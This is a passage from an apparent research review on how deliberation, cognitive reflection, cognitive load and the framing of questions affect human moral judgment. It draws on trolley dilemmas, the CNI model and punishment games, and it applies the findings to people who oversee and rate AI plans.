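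Even if Greene is right about the two systems, a patient who has lost an emotional reaction is a poor model of a healthy overseer who thinks for longer. The healthy overseer still has the reaction and can use the extra time to consider either side of the question. Greene's revised theory predicts the effect of presentation more clearly than the effect of time. An overseer who sees a plan as a table of lives saved and lost would probably rely more on the system that compares outcomes than one who reads about what will happen to a patient affected by the plan, even if both take an hour.

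### Three ways to reach the same answer

Someone who accepts the sacrifice in a trolley case may care a great deal about saving lives, have little regard for the rule against killing, or simply prefer acting to not acting. The standard dilemmas cannot separate these motives, because acting always breaks a rule and saves more people.

The CNI model separates the influence of consequences, norms and inaction on moral judgments by varying the dilemma. Suppose a doctor could take a scarce drug from a patient who would die without it. In some versions, this would save five other patients, and in others it would only spare them mild discomfort. The doctor may instead have to decide whether to stop a colleague from taking the drug, so that acting protects the patient and follows the norm against harm.

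| Is it acceptable to ... | Judging by consequences | Judging by the rule against harm | Always favouring action |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the drug, saving five | yes | no | yes |
| take the drug, sparing five discomfort | no | no | yes |
| stop a colleague who would spare five discomfort | yes | yes | yes |
| stop a colleague who would save five | no | yes | yes |

The first row has the structure of a trolley case. Answers to all four versions let researchers estimate three numbers between 0 and 1. C is the probability that consequences decide the answer. If they do not, N is the probability that the rule decides it. If neither does, the person falls back on a general preference, and I is the probability of choosing inaction. In the trolley-type version, the probability of accepting the harm is therefore

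C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

With the typical values C = 0.26, N = 0.56 and I = 0.54, this comes to 41%. Acceptance rises to 48% if C rises to 0.35, or if instead N falls to 0.35 or I falls to 0.32. An experimenter who used only trolley cases could not tell these three changes apart and might attribute them all to concern for the greater good. A designer would want to know which had happened, because an overseer who has come to care less about rules, or who likes to see the AI act, may also approve harmful plans that save nobody.

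Quinlan and Cohen object that the model does not account for mistakes. If someone cares about consequences but misreads the numbers, the model counts the wrong answer as a lack of concern for consequences. Low values of C and N may therefore partly reflect carelessness.

### Thinking about reasons

Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, used the model to study what people think about rather than how long they think. Participants judged 48 dilemmas (12 scenarios in four versions each). Some were told to trust their gut reactions. Others were told to think of reasons that would justify their answers, and knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves at the end. The second and third experiments were preregistered.

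| Experiment | Participants | N, relying on intuition | N, thinking about reasons | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 online workers in the US | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 249 students in the US | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 503 online participants in the UK | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Thinking about reasons raised sensitivity to moral norms in all three experiments. It had no consistent effect on sensitivity to consequences, which rose only in the second experiment, or on the preference for inaction, which fell slightly in the first and rose in the second. These results are nearly the opposite of what Greene's theory suggests, since reasoning should have increased the weight people gave to consequences.

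The third experiment included another group, who had to take a moment to think about their gut reactions. Their N was 0.59, about the same as for people who followed their intuition. All three groups also spent about 27 or 28 seconds per dilemma, so the result came from the search for a justification, not from extra time.

A study that used only trolley-type dilemmas would have missed this. In the pooled data from all three experiments, the answers changed only slightly.

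| Version of the dilemma | Accepted the action without thinking about reasons | Accepted it after thinking about reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Action does harm, benefits exceed costs | 41% | 39% |
| Action does harm, costs exceed benefits | 15% | 13% |
| Action prevents harm, benefits exceed costs | 83% | 85% |
| Action prevents harm, costs exceed benefits | 56% | 58% |

Each figure moves by only about two points, and the change in the first row, the trolley-type version, could easily be due to chance. But people became less willing to do harm and more willing to prevent it, whatever the balance of benefits, and the model detects that pattern. The pooled effect on N was d = 0.31. It became much smaller, but did not disappear, when Ng and colleagues dropped five scenarios with possible flaws, and again when they calculated the three numbers by a different method.

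The effect may depend on having an audience. Only the people in the reasons group expected to explain their answers, and people tend to think better of those who respect moral rules than of those who break them for the greater good. Ng and colleagues accept that participants may have moved towards answers that are easy to defend. They also did not record participants' thoughts, so they do not know whether participants thought about rules.

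The audience might be relevant to oversight, because a hospital that asks its overseers to justify each rating in writing puts them in much the same situation as the reasons group. Ng and colleagues' results suggest that this requirement, which improved reasoning in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, would also make overseers somewhat stricter about plans that do direct harm. Some designers would welcome that and others would consider it a bias.

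Other studies with the CNI model have found mixed effects of effort and time. Ng and colleagues report that cognitive load strengthened the preference for inaction in two experiments but did not change C or N, while time pressure lowered C in another. In a follow-up, telling people to deliberate did not change C.

### Willingness to harm and concern for everyone

Sacrificial dilemmas also leave out most of what utilitarians believe. Utilitarians are supposed to give a stranger's welfare the same weight as a friend's or their own, which usually means helping people rather than harming them. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures support for this impartial beneficence separately from support for instrumental harm. The questions on instrumental harm include whether it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others, and those on impartial beneficence include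 whether people must sacrifice a leg if that is the only way to save someone's life. People with more empathic concern tend to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, and people with more psychopathic traits tend to score higher on instrumental harm.

*Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (Capraro, Everett and Earp, 2019) tested whether intuition affects both attitudes. In the first study, 263 Americans and other online workers read that many people believe good decisions come from either emotion or reason. They then relied on the one they had read about to answer the questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

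| Attitude | Told to rely on emotion | Told to rely on reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | 3.54 | 4.27 |
| Impartial beneficence | 4.14 | 4.02 |

People in the reason group were clearly more willing to accept harm (d of about 0.5), but no more committed to helping everyone equally. Two preregistered studies, which brought the total to 970 people, supported the same contrast. If deliberation made people better utilitarians, both scores should have risen. So if overseers approve more sacrifices after reasoning, designers shouldn't assume they have become more concerned for humanity at large.

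The effect calls for caution because it is about eight times the average in the 2024 meta-analysis and comes from nearly the same kind of wording that produced the exceptional results on cooperation. Participants may have taken "rely on reason" as a hint to sound hard-headed. Taking the emotion prompt as a request to be nice would not fully explain the pattern, since the prompt should then have raised impartial beneficence as well, and it hardly did. But the first study had no group without instructions, so it cannot establish whether the reason prompt raised acceptance of harm or the emotion prompt lowered it.

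### What is left of the prediction?

Giving overseers more time would probably do little to change how often they approve of harm for a good end. The meta-analysis suggests that the shift towards approval is plausibly between zero and about five percentage points, based on manipulations that last seconds or minutes. For an approval-directed agent, even five points would matter only in close cases. Raising the approval rate for a sacrificial plan from 48% to 53% could put it ahead of an alternative that half of the overseers approve, but would make no difference if 90% approved the alternative.

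The instructions that come with the extra time could matter more than the time itself. Capraro and colleagues' reason prompt was associated with greater acceptance of harm, while Ng and colleagues' request for reasons was associated with greater respect for rules. A designer would see both as ways to make overseers more reflective. Rewriting one sentence in the guidelines could therefore make an oversight process more or less tolerant of harm.

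Real plans also leave more to investigate than the dilemmas do. In a trolley case, we are told that the stranger's body will stop the trolley and that nothing else will. An overseer who reads that closing a night ward will free money to save more patients elsewhere has no such guarantee, and can spend an hour checking whether the savings are real or whether a cheaper rota would be enough. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, reports that people are less sensitive to consequences when outcomes are uncertain. An overseer may therefore turn against the plan after finding that its benefits are doubtful, or come to support it after confirming them, without changing their mind about when harm is justified.

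## Do people who score high on cognitive reflection judge differently?

A designer who wants considered judgments could choose overseers who are habitually reflective instead of asking overseers to think for longer. The Cognitive Reflection Test is a quick way to find such people. On average, high scorers accept harm for a greater good slightly more often than low scorers, and they are more tolerant of conduct that offends people but harms nobody. Both correlations are weak, and we can't infer from them what low scorers would decide if they thought harder.

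Researchers report these links as correlations. A correlation (r) ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two measures have no linear relationship. Its square is the share of variation the measures have in common, so an r of 0.1 means they share 1% of their variation.

### What the test measures

The original test has three problems. One is the bat-and-ball problem, and another concerns a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day. If the patch takes 48 days to cover a lake, how long does it take to cover half of it? The answer is 47 days, because the patch doubles from half the lake to the whole lake on the last day. The tempting answer is 24 days, half of 48, but a patch that covered half the lake on day 24 would cover all of it on day 25.

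Someone who answers a cognitive reflection question correctly has presumably noticed the easy answer and checked it, so psychologists use the number of correct answers to measure how habitually people check their intuitions. The habit seems stable. Among 3,302 people who took the test more than once, first and last scores correlated at 0.81, and still at 0.76 when the tests were more than two years apart.

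The problems also require arithmetic, so a person who checks carefully but struggles with numbers can score zero. When one team scored numerical skill and reflection separately, numerical skill explained why the test predicted good financial decisions, and reflection added nothing to the prediction. Other researchers found that scores predicted resistance to common reasoning errors even after they controlled for cognitive ability. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, tried problems with no obvious tempting answer. These predicted moral judgment just as well, which suggests that the test's link to moral judgment may not depend on overriding an intuition.

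Many people also know the answers already. In *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, Gouiran and Cova (2024) gave the test to 455 Americans recruited online, and only 196 had seen fewer than two of the three problems before. In a student project, *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, Pereira (2024) used less famous questions, but 63% of participants still found them at least somewhat familiar, and participants more familiar with them tended to score higher (r = 0.25). Using this test to hire overseers would make the problem worse, because applicants would look up the answers.

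### How well do scores predict moral judgment?

The early evidence came from *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012), which reported a strong link between test scores and acceptance of sacrifices. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) lists later studies of this link, including two by Aktaş, Yılmaz and Bahçekapılı and one from a large replication project, *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova and colleagues, 2018). The table adds more recent results.

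| Study | People | Correlation between score and acceptance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues | 41 | 0.39 |
| Aktaş and colleagues, first study | 269 | 0.15 |
| Aktaş and colleagues, second study | 246 | 0.00 |
| Cova and colleagues | 316 | 0.08 |
| Gouiran and Cova, second study | 455 | −0.02 |
| Gouiran and Cova, third study | 428 | 0.14 |
| Pereira, average of two groups | 160 | 0.18 |

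The average correlation, weighted by sample size, is about 0.08, so test scores account for less than 1% of the variation in these judgments. The largest correlation comes from the smallest sample, and only from the people in it who took the test before judging the dilemmas. Those who judged the dilemmas first showed no correlation.

Experience with surveys could produce a link this small. In Pereira's data, people who already knew the dilemmas scored higher on the test (r = 0.33) and were more accepting of the harm (r = 0.30). Familiarity would create a correlation of about 0.10 (0.33 × 0.30) between scores and acceptance even if reflection had no influence.

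Intelligence is a less likely explanation. Bostyn and colleagues gave 675 people a timed set of logic problems or a vocabulary test and found that scores correlated at −0.02 with acceptance of harm. Intelligence correlates at about 0.42 with the Cognitive Reflection Test. If intelligence fully explained the average correlation of 0.08 between that test and acceptance of harm, it would have to correlate with acceptance at about 0.19 (0.08 divided by 0.42), well above what they found.

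Bostyn and colleagues infer that any link between cognitive reflection and moral judgment must come from people's motivation to think, not their ability. But in Gouiran and Cova's second study, scores on a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking had a correlation of only 0.01 with acceptance of harm.

### Approving more sacrifices or telling them apart

The largest set of studies is in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020), which reports eight studies with 4,204 participants, although the listed samples add up to 3,411. The first two studies compared answers to ordinary sacrificial dilemmas with scores on questionnaires and reasoning tests, and the average link was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some participants had judged the dilemmas up to twelve years before they filled in the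 questionnaires, which would weaken any real link. In the third study, which scanned the brains of 50 people, those who accepted more sacrifices had a thicker cortex in one region involved in reasoning, but the sample is small for this kind of comparison.

The other five studies used process dissociation, a simpler forerunner of the CNI model. Participants judge pairs of dilemmas. In one member of a pair, researchers harm animals to develop a life-saving drug, and in the other they do it to develop a cosmetic. Call the first kind of harm worthwhile and the second pointless. Two numbers then describe each person:

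U = share of pointless harms refused − share of worthwhile harms refused

D = share of worthwhile harms refused ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose one overseer refuses nine of ten pointless harms and four of ten worthwhile ones, which gives a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8. A second overseer refuses four of ten in both cases, which gives a U of 0 and a D of 0.4. Both accept six of the ten worthwhile harms, so they would look identical in a study of trolley cases, even though only the first pays attention to what the harm achieves.

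Patil and colleagues found that people who reasoned more or better had higher U on average, though the link was significant for only some of the measures. They found no link with D. Because people can exaggerate their thoughtfulness in a questionnaire, four of the studies measured it with a game. In one version, players choose spaceships that fly to planets with changing amounts of treasure. A player who finds a rich planet can repeat the choice that led there or work out which other ships go there. Players who planned in the second way tended to have higher U, but Patil and colleagues describe the support for this link as modest.

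U measures how well a person separates worthwhile harms from pointless ones, so it can rise without any rise in approval, as it did in Gouiran and Cova's third study. One of their tests used logic problems with misleading conclusions, such as "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly." This argument is valid but its conclusion is false, so people who judge it by its conclusion get it wrong.

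| Measure | Link with accepting worthwhile harm | Link with U | Link with U, careless or callous answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Logic problems | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Open-minded thinking questionnaire | −0.11 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

People who did well on the logic problems accepted worthwhile harms about as often as everyone else, but they refused more of the pointless ones. An overseer like this who reviewed plans to close hospital wards at night would be better at distinguishing a closure that pays for life-saving treatment elsewhere from one that pays for a new lobby, but she would not approve more closures.

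Some of these correlations may only reflect attention. A person who answers at random refuses half of each kind, which gives a U of zero, and will also do badly on logic problems. The last column leaves out everyone who accepted more than three of the ten pointless harms. Without them, the correlations for logic and open-mindedness shrink but remain clearly above zero, while the Cognitive Reflection Test's correlation of 0.12 could be due to chance.

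Byrd and Conway (2019), *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs*, is best known for finding, across two studies, that scores on arithmetic problems like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test predicted only utilitarian tendencies (U), whereas scores on logic problems predicted both utilitarian and deontological tendencies (U and D). Byrd suggested in FSU's *Making sense of morality* that people who refuse harm may reason about what a moral rule implies, while utilitarians reason about the consequences of an act. Gouiran and Cova also found that logic scores correlated with higher D (r = 0.25), but the correlation fell to 0.01 once they removed people who accepted many pointless harms. Inattention may therefore also explain part of the link between logic scores and D.

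### Permitting a sacrifice and recommending it

In most of these studies, participants judge whether a sacrifice is acceptable. A utilitarian holds the stronger view that the person ought to make it. *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?* (Royzman, Landy and Leeman, 2015) tested the two views separately. According to Gouiran and Cova, high scorers in that paper were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but optional (r = 0.17 and 0.29 in two studies). They were no more likely to call it required (r = −0.03 and −0.13) or to say that they would do it themselves (r = 0.04).

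One explanation is that reflective people see considerations on both sides and hesitate to condemn either choice. Gouiran and Cova propose that reflective people are also more lenient in general. To measure leniency, the researchers asked participants to judge minor misdeeds that leave little to weigh up, such as a woman not cleaning up after her dog because she is cold and has no bag. Participants with higher logic scores tended to judge more leniently in both main studies (r = 0.15 and 0.23), while those with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test did so only in the first (r = 0.10, compared with 0.01 in the second).

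An approval-directed agent's behavior would depend on whether designers ask overseers to permit plans or to recommend one. If designers discard only the plans that overseers call unacceptable, lenient overseers will let more harmful plans through. If designers instead ask which plan is best, an overseer who considers the ward closure permissible may still prefer to keep the ward open, so leniency need not change what the agent does.

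### Giving and cooperation

In Gouiran and Cova's second study, high scorers were also less inclined to condemn people who declined to make a large sacrifice for others, such as someone who buys a house instead of giving the money to charity (r = −0.14). They cite a 2015 study by Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González in which high scorers were less likely to help others when doing so was very costly.

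*Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Simpson, 2024) found that high scorers were more accepting of sacrifice for the greater good, whether of oneself or of someone else. This can be consistent with the seemingly opposite earlier result, since a lenient person can accept a hero's choice to die for others and also excuse someone who refuses. Readers also give up nothing when they accept self-sacrifice in a story. These results therefore do not establish whether reflective overseers would be more selfish or more generous when their own interests were at stake.

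### Can the test make people reflect?

Paxton and colleagues used the test to prompt reflection as well as to measure it. They reasoned that people who had just caught themselves making a mistake would be more careful with the next question. Some participants took the test before judging three dilemmas, and others took it afterward. In one dilemma, a submarine captain can save his crew's oxygen only by shooting a sailor who is already dying. Participants rated how acceptable each killing was from 1 to 7, and those who had taken the test first gave higher ratings.

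| Experiment | People | Test first | Dilemmas first | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Cova and colleagues | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 | 0.13 |
| Fereday, a 2019 student replication | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 | −0.08 |
| Pereira | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 | −0.18 |

The original difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), and none of the three replications found a significant one. Bostyn and colleagues report the result from Cova and colleagues with the opposite sign. With either sign, the three replications average between −0.14 and 0.01, and the upper end of a 95% interval around the higher figure is only about 0.17. Gouiran and Cova varied the order in both of their main studies, with 883 people in all, and found no effect. The one successful follow-up, a 2014 study that Paxton co-wrote, had 17 participants.

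The replication project's 20 teams repeated 40 studies from experimental philosophy, and about 70% of the results held up, so a general tendency in the project to produce failures probably does not explain this one. A likelier reason is that three short puzzles do not put people in a reflective frame of mind. If so, the replications do not show whether real reflection would change the ratings, but they rule out a puzzle at the start of a shift as an easy way to change overseers' judgments.

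### Choosing reflective people

Selecting overseers who score high and making existing overseers reflect are different interventions, and the correlations are evidence only about selection. Suppose Maria solves all three problems and accepts a sacrifice that Tom, who solves none, refuses. They may also differ in schooling, religion and temperament, and an hour of thought would not remove those differences. Gouiran and Cova describe experiments by Ward and King in which reflective people were more tolerant of harmless offences even when everyone had to answer quickly, so giving other people more time might not make them as tolerant. The two interventions can also have different effects. Patil and colleagues found that reflective people were more sensitive to consequences, whereas Ng and colleagues made people more sensitive to moral rules by asking them to think of reasons.

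Suppose half of all candidates would approve a certain sacrifice, and the designer hires the top tenth of scorers. If scores and willingness to approve both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.08, about 56% of those hired would approve it. The spread of their views would shrink by less than 1%, so they would disagree about sacrifices almost as much as unselected overseers would.

Selecting people for high scores could still remove a minority view. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* found that high scorers tend to condemn only conduct that does harm, and that differences in politics, education and age did not fully explain this. *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* reviews earlier research showing that low scorers are also more often religious and socially conservative.

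For example, an AI might propose letting trainee surgeons practise on patients who have just died, without telling the families. Suppose a fifth of the candidates for a review panel would strongly condemn this as a violation of the dead, even if it harmed nobody. Gouiran and Cova's second study found a correlation of 0.22 between test scores and tolerance of harmless offences. With a correlation of that size, hiring only the top tenth of scorers would cut the share of objectors from 20% to just over 10%, and raise the chance that a panel of ten had no objectors from 11% to about a third.

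Whether that would improve the panel depends on whether the objection is sound, and the lily-pad problem doesn't test that. A designer could select careful overseers without losing such views by choosing the highest scorers within each religious and political group instead of overall.

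## Does deliberation work differently when people judge someone else's conduct?

In most cooperation experiments, people decide what to do with their own money. An overseer instead judges the actions or proposals of someone else, usually a machine. Deliberation could affect these judgments differently, because the overseer may have less to gain personally and more to work out, such as who did what and why. There is less evidence about judging others than about cooperation and giving. Most of it comes from games in which people pay to punish a cheat, though in a few experiments bystanders divide other people's money or assign blame. The most consistent result is that hurried or distracted people punish less selectively.

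### Paying to punish a cheat

In moral punishment, someone who cooperated pays to penalise someone who defected. If people are intuitively selfish, they need to deliberate to accept the cost, so time pressure should make moral punishment rarer. If the urge to retaliate is intuitive, deliberating should remind people of the cost, so time pressure should make moral punishment more common.

Many researchers tested how deliberation affects punishment with the ultimatum game, treating the rejection of an unfair offer as punishment. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of these studies found more rejections when people were hurried or distracted and fewer after a delay, while others found no effect or the opposite. Rejections are also ambiguous, since a player may reject an offer to punish the other person or because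 they do not want to cooperate.

Philippsen and colleagues therefore used a game that separates the two decisions. Each participant played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each time with a new partner, whose photograph they saw. If both cooperated, each gained 10 cents, and if both defected, neither gained anything. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 cents and the cooperator lost 10. The participant then saw what the partner had done and could pay a few cents to punish them. Each cent paid removed 10 cents from the partner's account. Participants learned only afterwards that the partners were computer programs, half of which cooperated.

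Some people punish whatever their partner has done, so simply counting punishments can mislead. The researchers handled this with a statistical model. Let b be the probability that someone punishes for no reason connected with the outcome. The model estimates b from rounds in which both players cooperated, where there is nothing to punish. Let P be the probability that a cooperator punishes a defector because of the defection. The total probability of punishing the defector is then

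P + (1 − P)b.

Suppose that P is 0.6 and b is 0.05 when people take their time, and that haste changes them to 0.5 and 0.2. Haste then barely changes how often defectors get punished, from 62% to 60% of the time, but it raises the share of blameless partners who get punished from 5% to 20%. The model also has separate probabilities for defectors punishing a fellow defector and for defectors punishing a cooperator.

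### Three experiments on time and what people think about

In the first experiment, some participants had five seconds for each decision and others had no limit. In the second, some participants could punish at once, while others had to wait 30 seconds and read a request to think carefully about the decision. In the third, everyone waited 30 seconds. Half had to consider whether punishing was profitable and what it would do to their own balance, and the other half had to consider how fair the partner had been and whether the partner deserved punishment.

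| Comparison | Moral punishment | Defector punishes defector | Defector punishes cooperator | Indiscriminate punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit against none (206 people) | lower | same | higher | higher |
| Pause against none (508 people) | higher | higher | same | same |
| Thinking about self-interest against fairness (527 people) | lower | same | higher | higher |

All three differences in moral punishment were statistically significant in the published tests (p < 0.001). Their size in percentage points depends on how often people cooperated and punished. If participants cooperated in 60% of rounds, punished 60% of the partners who defected on them and punished 10% of those who cooperated with them, the test statistics imply differences in P of roughly 12, 8 and 7 points.

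The tests probably overstate how certain these results are, because they treat a person's 20 choices as independent, although someone who punishes one defector is likely to punish the next. If each participant made six relevant choices with a correlation of 0.4 between them, the true margins of error would be about 1.7 times as large, and all three results would be borderline significant. The researchers also did not preregister the study.

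The second experiment is the most relevant to reflective overseers. Its compulsory wait raised the median time for a punishment decision from 2.8 to 37.4 seconds, although such waits often fail to slow people down. The extra time made participants, including those who had defected themselves, punish defectors more, but it did not make them punish cooperators more. They seem to have become stricter about defection. Because the punishment options stayed on the screen throughout the wait, participants may have inferred that they were expected to punish, but a general expectation to punish should also have increased indiscriminate punishment.

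Hurried participants in the first experiment may have punished more cooperators because they misread the result of the round. That can't explain the results of the second experiment, where nobody had a time limit.

In the third experiment, the content of people's thoughts changed their decisions even though everyone waited equally long. The experiment had no group that deliberated freely, so we can't tell whether the fairness question raised moral punishment or the self-interest question lowered it. Punishing costs money and earns nothing, so people whom the self-interest question led to think about their balance should have punished less in every situation, yet they punished cooperators more. The question may have made them care about finishing ahead of their partner.

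Philippsen and colleagues suggest that unguided deliberation raised moral punishment because people thought about fairness, and that the partners' photographs may have encouraged this. A hospital could unintentionally influence its overseers in the same way through the wording of its forms. An overseer rating a plan to close a night ward may spend an hour thinking about the budget if the first question on the form is "What would this save?" The overseer could reach a different verdict in the same time if the first question is "Who would lose care, and is that fair?"

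Unlike overseers, the punishers in these experiments paid for each punishment, though only a few cents. They had also just lost money because of the partners they punished for moral reasons, so their decisions mix judgment with retaliation.

### Punishing the wrong people

*Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, used cognitive load instead of a time limit. About half of the 206 participants had to classify musical tones continuously while they played. These players engaged in less moral punishment and more indiscriminate punishment than undistracted players. Load and time pressure had similar effects, so it is less likely that either result comes from a quirk of the method.

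*The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a related pattern among Chinese students playing a two-person public goods game. Before the first of ten rounds, some students memorised an eight-digit number and others a three-digit one, which they had to recall after the last round. In the version with punishment, which 130 students played, each token spent on punishing removed three from the partner.

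| Average number of rounds, out of ten | Three digits | Eight digits |
|---|---|---|
| Punished someone who gave less than they did | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Punished someone who gave as much or more | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Only the second row shows a clear difference. Under the heavier load, 58% of all punishments fell on people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, compared with 39% under the lighter load. The share of free riders who got punished hardly differed (73% and 76%). These similar shares don't necessarily contradict Mieth and colleagues, who found less moral punishment under load, because a rise in indiscriminate punishment can mask a fall in deliberate punishment of free riders, as in the example with 62% and 60%.

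Zhao and colleagues call the punishments in the second row antisocial, but that label is too strong for some of them. The category includes punishing a partner who gave the same amount, so it would count two players who both gave nothing and punished each other. Load also made contributions fall faster, which could have produced more such pairs.

These games have an advantage over moral dilemmas as evidence about oversight. Researchers can check whether the punished person had done anything wrong, so they can measure how accurate judgments are as well as whether they become harsher or more lenient. A distracted overseer who resembled these players would object to harmless plans more often than an undistracted one, but would catch about the same number of harmful plans. An average rating would show only that the overseer had become stricter.

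### Do bystanders cool down?

People who have just lost money may punish out of anger, which may soon fade, while bystanders have less to be angry about. *Potential influence of decision time on punishment behavior and its evaluation* (Maeda, Kumai and Hashimoto, 2022) compared victims and bystanders among Japanese undergraduates, all women. After reading that another player had behaved selfishly, participants had five seconds to choose how much to pay to punish that player, and later chose again without a time limit. Every yen they paid took three from the selfish player.

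| Role of the punisher | Yen deducted within five seconds | Yen deducted after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the cheat's group, one round (44 people) | 518 | 368 |
| Member of the cheat's group, told to expect more rounds (47) | 504 | 440 |
| Recipient who got nothing (23) | 783 | 509 |
| Uninvolved third party (23) | 822 | 913 |

The recipients cut their punishment by about a third after deliberation, while the third parties raised theirs slightly, a change that could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two roles was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it is based on only 46 people. Participants always made the hasty decision first. Before making the second, they rated how good an impression hasty and careful punishers made, and they preferred the careful ones. That task could have affected their second decision, so the drop among recipients may not come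 from deliberation alone.

The victims' results contradict those of Philippsen and colleagues, whose participants punished defectors more after a pause. The German experiments are more convincing because they used larger samples and random assignment. Cost may explain part of the disagreement, since the Japanese recipients could spend all of the 400 yen they had received, whereas the German players risked a few cents. Deliberation may remind people of the cost of punishing only when that cost is large enough to notice.

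Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Time Pressure Weakens Social Norm Maintenance in Third-Party Punishment*, tested only bystanders. Thirty-one participants in China watched one player divide money with another and decided whether to pay to punish the divider. In some rounds they had one second to decide. They punished the most unequal divisions 79% of the time under this limit and 88% of the time without it. The limit made no clear difference for equal or slightly unequal divisions. This suggests that hurried people were not merely pressing the wrong key more often, since that should also have made them punish more of the equal divisions.

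Neither study suggests that bystanders become more lenient when they have longer to think, but both are too small to establish that bystanders become stricter. Bystanders in both studies also had to pay to punish, and that cost may restrain people whether they decide quickly or deliberate. An overseer usually pays nothing to give a plan a low rating.

### Dividing other people's money

In this research, a spectator is someone who decides how others should share money but has nothing to gain or lose. This is close to an overseer's position, but few experiments vary how long or how hard spectators think. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (Persson and Tinghög, 2023) lists three earlier studies of impartial choices, which relied on the Cognitive Reflection Test, mouse movements and brain activity.

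The most informative experiment with spectators is in *Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions*. It had 322 participants choose between ways of dividing resources among other people. The choices pitted three principles against each other, as in this invented example:

| Principle | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
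| Most for the worst-off person | 40 | 50 | 60 | 150 |
| Largest total | 20 | 70 | 100 | 190 |

After a first round of choices, some participants reflected on similar decisions alone and others discussed them in pairs. Everybody then chose again individually. Discussion, unlike solitary reflection, led people to choose equal shares less often and the option that was best for the worst-off person more often. The researchers analysed about 7,500 utterances and concluded that some participants had chosen equality as a shortcut when they really cared about the poorest person. A partner immediately exposes the difference by asking why everyone should have 30 when everyone could have at least 40, a question that someone thinking alone may never consider.

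Persson and Tinghög's own preregistered experiment compared choices about one's own money with judgments of other people's conduct. Half of the 1,500 participants had to answer quickly and half had to wait. They first chose between divisions of money that affected themselves, such as 10 each, or 8 for themselves and 16 for a stranger. Those with a seven-second limit favoured equality more, and a larger total less, than those with a seven-second delay. All participants then judged transactions between other people, such as the sale of kidneys for transplant, that many find repugnant. The researchers expected time pressure to increase disapproval, but it had no effect.

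This comes closest to directly testing whether haste matters less when people judge others, and haste does seem to matter less. But the two parts also differed in subject and in time limit, which was 10 or 35 seconds for the judgments, so the null result may not be due to having no stake.

The way options are presented can substantially change spectators' decisions, even if thinking time does not. In *context and preferences for equality in the spectator game*, spectators could take money from the richer of two people and give it to the poorer. When the researchers made the option of leaving things alone more salient, while keeping the possible amounts the same, the share of spectators who chose it rose from 12.3% to 38.0%. This increase is several times as large as the plausible effects of thinking time on cooperation or on approval of harm. A prominent "no change" button on an overseer's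 screen could therefore influence verdicts more than an extra half-minute of thought.

### Blame for accidents

Overseers also have to judge actions that have already gone wrong. Suppose a hospital's AI sends a patient to a ward where the patient catches an infection. No record had mentioned the infection, so the AI had no way to foresee it. Adults usually excuse a person who causes harm by accident, but they do so less when their minds are busy.

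In *A non-mentalistic cause-based heuristic in human social evaluations*, participants watched cartoons in which one character harmed another, sometimes unintentionally. They normally judged the accidental offender leniently, but they judged that character harshly when they had to perform a difficult verbal task at the same time. The researchers found no sign that the task made intentions harder to notice than causes. Participants apparently still recognised that the harm was an accident but gave this less weight.

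A later paper, *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Intent‐Based Moral Judgment* (2021), also reports that load makes adults focus more on outcomes, much as young children do. Load doesn't seem to make people more likely to see bad intentions, though. In *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024) ran two experiments in which participants classified ambiguous actions as deliberate or not, and load made no difference. These results suggest that thinking helps people use what they know about intentions more than it helps them work out what those intentions are.

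People under cognitive load also gave fewer reasons for their moral judgments in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, a preregistered study with 1,686 participants. A hospital that asks busy overseers to justify their ratings may therefore get thin justifications even for sound ratings.

If these findings extend to AI, distracted overseers would punish an AI for bad luck, and giving them time to think would lead them to consider what it could have known. Having overseers rate an action before it has any consequences, as Farquhar and colleagues' training method does, also avoids the problem because they have no outcome to react to.

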